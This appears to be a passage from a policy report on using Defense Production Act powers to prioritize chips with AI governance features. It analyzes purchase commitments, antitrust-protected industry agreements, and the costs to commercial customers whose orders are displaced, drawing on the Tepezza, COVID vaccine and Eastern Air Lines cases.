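A purchase commitment would be better used for the governance-equipped chip itself, because a designer has good reason to doubt that sales would recover the development cost. A commitment to buy the first 100,000 chips would remove much of that doubt. At $30,000 each, the government would be promising up to $3 billion, and Congress would have to act first because that is four times the fund's cap.

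### How soon new capacity could produce anything

Amkor's schedule allows about 27 months from groundbreaking in October 2025 to production in early 2028. If Congress provided money early in 2027 and an agency signed an award by mid-year, a new packaging plant on the same schedule would start production in the autumn of 2029 and take more months to reach full volume. Wafer plants take longer. TSMC first bought land in Arizona in 2020 and is only now raising output at its first plant there.

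Adding machines to a building already under construction would be faster. Amkor, for instance, could equip more of its Arizona campus at the start, with government money covering the extra cost. But machines are scarce, and TSMC's finance chief said in October that equipment supply was tight and that the company was working with its suppliers well in advance. If Commerce allowed it, a rating could move Amkor ahead of other buyers at American toolmakers, but many packaging machines come from Asia and Europe.

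Title III suits a program for a new chip better than an effort to get more Blackwell accelerators in 2027. A plant that opened in 2029 would come too late for that effort, but it could be ready before the new chip's design or soon after it. Work on the plant and the chip would have to begin at about the same time, because waiting for a working prototype before paying for packaging could add another two years to the program.

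### Voluntary agreements between competitors

Chip companies could also speed production by coordinating, but competitors that share production plans or divide up work risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708, a permanent provision of the Act, gives companies a defense against antitrust claims for actions they take under an approved voluntary agreement.

The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or to preparations for it. An official then invites companies to draft an agreement, and the government must supervise their meetings. Before the agreement takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the Federal Trade Commission and find that the companies couldn't reasonably achieve its purpose in a way that harmed competition less.

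In a June 2026 memo on munitions, President Trump assigned the use of this power to the Defense Secretary. CBS News reported that Michael Cadenazzi, the official in charge, had been working on an agreement since around the previous September, about nine months before the memo. He wanted companies from across the defense industry to discuss problems in their supply chains. The process was faster during the pandemic, when Trump delegated the power for medical supplies in late March 2020 and FEMA had an agreement in force by mid-August, less than five months later.

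A chip agreement could be useful while the governance-equipped chip was still being designed. Nvidia, AMD and Intel could agree on a common licensing circuit, so that inspectors would not have to learn three systems. TSMC, Amkor and Intel could compare their packaging schedules and decide which would test the new design first. Memory companies could tell the others how many memory stacks they expected to have, which would reduce the risk that a new packaging line would sit half idle.

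Sharing memory forecasts would need particular care. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices in the United States. The Justice Department would probably want to keep prices out of the talks and have companies send sensitive figures to officials rather than to one another. The Act's protection would not bind competition authorities in South Korea, Taiwan or Europe, so lawyers there might advise their clients not to take part.

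An agreement could affect output within months only by making better use of existing lines. For example, Intel might find room in New Mexico for a package that Amkor couldn't start until 2028. Even then, engineers would need time to adapt and test the package. For a new chip, an agreement in 2027 could let them do that testing during the design, which would save some of the months between the first good wafer and the first finished accelerator.

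## What displacing commercial production would cost, and who would pay

If a plant is already full, it can make governance-equipped chips sooner only by making other chips later. The sales value of the delayed chips is a poor measure of what the delay costs, because it counts late sales as lost and leaves out most of the harm to the people waiting for the chips.

### Four kinds of cost

Suppose a cloud company has ordered 1,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, and a rated order delays them by 13 weeks. The late chips have a sales value of $30 million.

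The chipmaker may lose very little. If it receives the $30 million 13 weeks late and values money at 10% a year, the delay costs it about $750,000. It avoids that loss if the government's order fills the same production slots at the same price.

The chipmaker would lose much more if the cloud company canceled and nobody else wanted the chips. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 75.0% for the quarter to 26 July 2026, so production costs took up a quarter of its revenue. At that margin, losing a $30 million order would cost $22.5 million in profit. But while customers are queuing for chips, another would usually take them.

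The cloud company loses the use of the chips while it waits. If it could rent out each one for $3 an hour, 80% of the time, 1,000 chips would bring in about $5.2 million over 13 weeks. It would recover some of this later, because the chips would stay in use until 13 weeks after they would otherwise have been retired, but newer models would probably have pushed rents down by then. While it waits, it might also be paying for an empty building and an unused power connection.

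The cloud company's customers could lose more than they would have paid in rent, for instance if a drug company had to postpone a research project. They might not be able to rent chips elsewhere. NVIDIA (2025) quoted Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, as saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (GPUs are the type of processor in its accelerators).

Buyers whose chips arrive on time may also pay more. If rated orders took a tenth of all accelerators and commercial buyers still spent the same total on the rest, the average price would rise by about 11%. Most of that increase would be a transfer from buyers to chipmakers, not a loss to the economy as a whole, but a university or start-up would still have to pay it.

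### Three illustrations from Nvidia's revenue

Nvidia's data-center business brought in $89.0 billion in the quarter ending 26 July 2026, according to NVIDIA (2026), and $107.6 billion in the quarter ending 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

The table uses the October figure. Its entries are illustrations, not forecasts. They treat all of the revenue as coming from accelerators, although some comes from networking equipment and other processors.

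| Illustration | Share of a quarter's sales | Sales affected | Nvidia's own revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same customers take governance-equipped chips | 1.2% | about $1.3 billion | Falls by that amount if wafers are the limit, hardly at all if packaging is |
| A tenth of output goes to a government buyer | 10% | about $10.8 billion | Roughly unchanged, because the government pays |
| All output stops for a month | one third | about $36 billion | Falls at first, then recovers as far as plants can catch up |

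Based on the July figure, the same shares come to $1.1 billion, $8.9 billion and about $30 billion. One quarter's growth raised each amount by a fifth.

### If the same customers take the new chips

Suppose Nvidia adds governance features to every accelerator, its customers keep buying, and the features make each processor die 1% larger. The 1% figure is cautious, since the licensing design Ansari describes would use only about 0.5% of the H100's transistors.

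An 800-square-millimetre die would grow to 808. The formula for dies per wafer in the previous section gives 64.8 dies at the original size and 64.0 at the larger one, a loss of 1.2%. The loss exceeds 1% because larger dies waste more of the wafer's edge. A foundry can use only whole dies, so the real loss depends on the layout and could be zero.

Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random and 60% of the original dies work, the number of good dies would drop by about 1.7%, which would raise the loss to $1.8 billion a quarter.

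These losses occur only if wafer supply limits production. For the program of one million accelerators in the previous section, a fixed supply of wafers would yield 12,000 fewer chips, worth $360 million at $30,000 each. If packaging is the limit, the foundry can make up the difference by starting about 620 more wafers, which would cost around $12 million at a hypothetical $20,000 each. Packaging seems to be the tighter limit now, so the cost is probably closer to $12 million.

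The added die area may be one of the smaller costs of the features. If the new circuits slowed every chip by 2%, users would lose more computing power than they would from the larger dies. Designing and testing the features would also cost money, and some customers might refuse to buy a chip that an outside authority could slow down.

The largest risk is probably a delayed product launch. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. If adding a licensing circuit delayed a similar launch by three months, customers could buy the older generation in the meantime, but each foundry production slot would yield less computing power.

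### If a tenth of output goes to the government

A tenth of Nvidia's sales in the October quarter is about $10.8 billion, or roughly 360,000 accelerators at $30,000 each. Nvidia would receive about the same revenue from a different buyer, so the burden would fall on the commercial customers who have to wait.

If those customers shared the delay equally and output stayed flat, each would wait about nine days longer, a tenth of a 13-week quarter. The delay would continue after the government had received its chips, because commercial users would stay 360,000 accelerators behind until the factories made more than planned. At the rent in the earlier example, this shortfall would cost them about $1.9 billion a quarter.

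Growth in output would avoid displacing commercial orders only if factories could produce more than planned, or if some customers turned out to need less than they ordered. Nvidia's data-center revenue rose by $18.6 billion between the July and October quarters, well over the $10.8 billion that the government would take, but Nvidia's customers had presumably already ordered the extra chips.

The cost to the economy also depends on what the government does with its chips. If it put them in commercial data centers under an AI treaty, other users would get most of the computing power, and the program would mainly change who those users were. If the chips were stored in a warehouse until inspectors approved them, nobody would use them in the meantime.

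The delay might not be spread evenly, because DPAS lets the supplier decide which unrated customers wait. Large cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October quarter, and smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses for $47.5 billion. If Nvidia protected the large cloud companies, the smaller customers would lose about 23% of their deliveries for the quarter.

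State sales law may limit this kind of favoritism. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Commercial Code for sales of goods. Under the code, a seller that has certain excusable reasons for not filling all its orders must divide what it has among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way. But that standard leaves a lot of room for judgment, and a small customer might not want to sue the company it depends on for chips.

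### If all output stops for a month

A month without any output would delay about $36 billion of sales. A plant would need spare capacity to catch up. If it could run 5% above its normal rate, making up the lost month would take 20 months.

A rated order probably wouldn't stop production completely, however. A foundry can keep making the old chip while engineers test the new one, and it can run both designs during the changeover. Nvidia introduced Vera Rubin in the October quarter, and its data-center revenue still rose 21% from the quarter before.

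A complete stop would be more likely if a law banned the sale of accelerators without governance features before replacements were ready. The Act's priority powers would not impose such a ban, and a law that imposed one could avoid most of the damage by taking effect later.

### Why displaced customers usually can't recover their losses

A cloud company whose chips arrive late would normally seek damages under its contract with the supplier. But section 707, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, rules out damages for delays that result "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rated order. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection against claims* (1984) repeats this protection for DPAS, and neither provision funds compensation for the customer.

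Suing the government would probably not help. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for a year. The Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy some of that plate at a good price, and asked for compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court ruled that the government had frustrated Omnia's contract but had not taken it, and owed the company nothing.

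The dispute between Eastern Air Lines and McDonnell Douglas shows how large these losses can be and how hard they are to measure. Eastern had agreed to buy or lease nearly 100 jets for about half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived an average of 80 days late. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), the jury found none of the delay excusable and awarded $22.2 million before interest, about 4% of the jets' price.

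The appeals court overturned that award, in part because the Act also covers informal priorities, and ordered a new trial. The contracts also excused delays due to "governmental priorities", and the court said this clause applied even if the parties could have foreseen them. A chip customer that signed a similar contract could therefore lose its claim even if the Act did not protect the supplier.

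However, the ruling excused only delays caused by the government's priorities, and Eastern blamed poor management at Douglas, the planemaker that had signed the contracts. A new jury would have had to separate the two causes. Similarly, if a design fault had already delayed Nvidia's chips, a later rated order should not excuse the whole delay.

The experts in the Eastern case disagreed about whether late deliveries had cost the airline money. Eastern's witness put its lost profit at $23.4 million, while the manufacturer's witness thought the delays had saved it at least $1.3 million. Late chip deliveries could lead to similar disputes. A cloud company whose new building isn't ready loses nothing if its accelerators are late too, and may save money by paying for them later.

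The protection did not keep Douglas out of financial trouble either. Eastern paid for each plane on delivery, so late deliveries delayed its payments. Partly for that reason, Douglas ran so short of cash in 1966 that its creditors insisted on a merger, and McDonnell put more than $68 million into the company. Nvidia is in no such danger, but a small chip designer could be if a rated order at its foundry delayed its only product.

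### The patients who waited for Tepezza

In December 2020, orders under the Act led Catalent, a contract manufacturer, to cancel production slots for the drug Tepezza so that it could fill vials with COVID-19 vaccines. Tepezza, which Horizon Therapeutics sold, was the only drug the Food and Drug Administration had approved for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can damage sight.

About 2,000 patients may have gone without Tepezza for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One of them, Vicki Grant, had taken six of her eight doses. Her headaches came back, and her sight blurred so much that she stopped driving on freeways.

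Horizon's shares fell as much as 10% on news that vaccine production had disrupted its supply of Tepezza, according to Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply*. Bloomberg valued the company at $15 billion, so the loss would be about $1.5 billion. Eyewire News reported that supply resumed in April 2021, after regulators let Horizon make more vials in each production slot. Scrip's *With Return Of Tepezza Supply, Horizon Is Ready* reported that the company later expected more than $1.55 billion from Tepezza that year, despite missing a full quarter of revenue.

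The annual sales figure would understate the harm from the interruption because it doesn't measure the months in which patients' symptoms returned. Similarly, Nvidia could end the year with record sales even if some users' work lost its value while they waited for chips.

Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, describes the broken Tepezza contract and says that the number of similar cases is unknown. In March 2021, Becker's Hospital Review relayed an NPR report that the focus on vaccines was causing shortages of some drugs. Commerce could avoid this gap in the evidence for a chip program by requiring suppliers to report which deliveries they had delayed and by how long.

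The vaccines were probably worth far more than the drugs they displaced. Bown partly credits the rated contracts for the more than 250 million doses the United States had by the end of April 2021. A program for chips with built-in governance features would be harder to justify, because its benefit depends on a treaty that governments have not yet signed.

### When the priority product fails or is not needed

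Displaced customers can also lose their slots to a product that nobody uses. Bown reports that a plant run by Emergent BioSolutions had to shut for four months in 2021 because of poor manufacturing practices. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca both had priority-rated contracts, but roughly 195 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and 105 million of the AstraZeneca vaccine reportedly had to be destroyed because they were contaminated or had expired.

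A new accelerator could fail too. If engineers found a flaw in its licensing circuit after the foundry had processed 20,000 wafers, commercial customers would have waited for nothing. An agency could limit this risk by first placing a rated order for a small test batch, then placing the large order only once those chips worked.

Ratings can also outlast their purpose. The government removed them from the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccine contracts in June 2021, when regulators had not authorized any of the three for use in the United States. According to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*, the change might have little effect. Still, for some months these companies could get supplies ahead of unrated buyers to make vaccines that Americans weren't receiving. An order for governance-equipped chips should have a date on which officials must renew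 its rating or let it end.

### Foreign manufacturers and American supplies

The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, complained that American policy was cutting off its supplies. Its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, told a World Bank panel in March 2021 that the company needed American bags and filters to make Novavax's vaccine, Reuters reported. In April he publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw material exports (Fortune, 2021).

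A priority rating does not in itself ban exports, but if American orders take everything a supplier can make, it affects foreign customers in much the same way. AP reported that Moderna's chief executive, whose company had a rated contract, criticized export embargoes for causing shortages.

It's hard to tell how much of the problem the Act caused. The World Health Organization's chief scientist was warning of shortages of vials, glass, plastic and stoppers around the same time, according to Fierce Pharma's *U.S. focus on Pfizer production could delay manufacturing of other COVID-19 vaccines*. Poonawalla did not say whether his production of AstraZeneca's vaccine had suffered. India's total output passed the United States' in June 2021 and reached 1.6 billion doses by the end of the year, according to Bown. The complaint is therefore good evidence of problems with one product, but not with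 Indian vaccine production as a whole.

A chip program could cause similar disputes. If Commerce put an Arizona packaging plant ahead of other buyers at American toolmakers, plants in Taiwan and South Korea might receive their machines late. That could slow production of ordinary accelerators, and even of the memory that the governance-equipped chips need. Foreign governments could respond by putting their own companies first for memory, substrates or lithography machines. The United States would be badly placed for such a contest as long as it depends on other countries for so many production steps.

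### How customers and suppliers might adapt

If customers expect rated orders to take some of their chips, they may order more than they need. A company that wants 1,000 accelerators and expects to lose a tenth of its order has reason to order 1,111. If every customer did the same, the queue would grow by 11% without real demand increasing. Some customers might also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel the slower one.

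These inflated orders make a shortage look worse than it is. A foundry may build too much capacity if it believes them, or too little if it doesn't. TSMC's chief executive has acknowledged that adding up his customers' forecasts would exaggerate demand, so the Act would worsen an existing problem.

Companies are also trying to secure supplies years ahead. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to 25 October, mainly because of multiyear agreements for memory, according to Tom's Hardware. Contracts like these are worth less if a rated order can take priority over them. Suppliers outside the United States can promise delivery more reliably because a rating doesn't bind them.

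This could make American plants less attractive to customers, which is the opposite of what the government wants. The size of the effect depends on how often rated orders cause delays. In the earlier example, a 13-week delay cost the cloud company about 17% of the chips' price in lost rent. If one order in 40 were delayed this long, the average cost would be about 0.4% of the price, which is too little to drive many customers away. If one order in four were, the average cost would be more than 4%, and a customer might well ask for a discount or send its next order to Taiwan.

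Eastern threatened to change suppliers over late deliveries. In October 1967, it told McDonnell Douglas that the manufacturer's record would make it very difficult to choose the company's next airliner, the DC-10, over a competitor's.

Moving data centers abroad would do little for a cloud company that still bought its accelerators from Nvidia, because Nvidia's duty to fill rated orders would delay its other customers wherever they were. To avoid the delay, the company would have to change suppliers, or design its own accelerators and have them made in Taiwan. DPAS exempts items made only for a company's own use, so frequent ratings would give the largest cloud companies another reason to design their own chips, which most smaller companies can't afford to do.

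Price rules could also slow investment by suppliers. In a shortage, a supplier can normally raise prices, which gives it more money and a reason to expand. Bown suggests that price limits in rated vaccine contracts may have unintentionally worsened shortages of materials. A company making substrates or chemicals for a rated chip order might decide that adding a production line wasn't worth the cost. The agency could pay the company separately to expand.

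Companies without a rating may also start asking for one. Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020. It then had trouble getting materials, perhaps because suppliers were serving other vaccine makers first, and obtained a rating that December. Each request makes sense for the company making it, but every new rating increases competition among rated orders and further delays the remaining unrated customers.

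### Why a short, announced priority might cost little

Supporters of a chip program could argue that most of these costs arise because companies get little warning. Horizon announced in mid-December 2020 that Tepezza would run short by the end of the month. It had no time to find another manufacturer before the shortage, and was still seeking approval for a second one when supply resumed.

Pfizer had more warning of a similar conflict. In May 2020, seven months before regulators authorized its vaccine, it said it would spend $150 million to make room in its own plants and move more of its existing medicines to outside contractors. It chose which products to move and could arrange replacements before it needed the space. Planning was also much easier because Pfizer was displacing its own products rather than another company's.

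A cloud company with six months' notice could delay construction, keep its older accelerators running or rent computing power before prices rose. The agency could help by choosing a later delivery date. It could also time its order for when a new packaging line opens, so that existing customers would still get their usual number of chips and miss only part of an increase.

The government can also shield some civilian customers from displacement. From the Korean War until the Vietnam War, production of commercial airliners had the same DO rating as military aircraft, because officials considered it important to both the economy and national defense. When the Pentagon tried to remove that rating in the mid-1960s, the aviation industry's objections kept it in place. Commerce could rate orders for chips that support power grids or emergency services, if those orders qualified as national defense.

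Advance notice lets customers plan, but it also gives them time to hoard. If the government announced in January that it would take a tenth of production starting in July, customers would have six months to inflate their orders. Nvidia could remove much of the incentive to do so by dividing the remaining chips according to what each customer bought in the previous year. That would penalize fast-growing start-ups, so Nvidia might need to reserve a small share for new customers.
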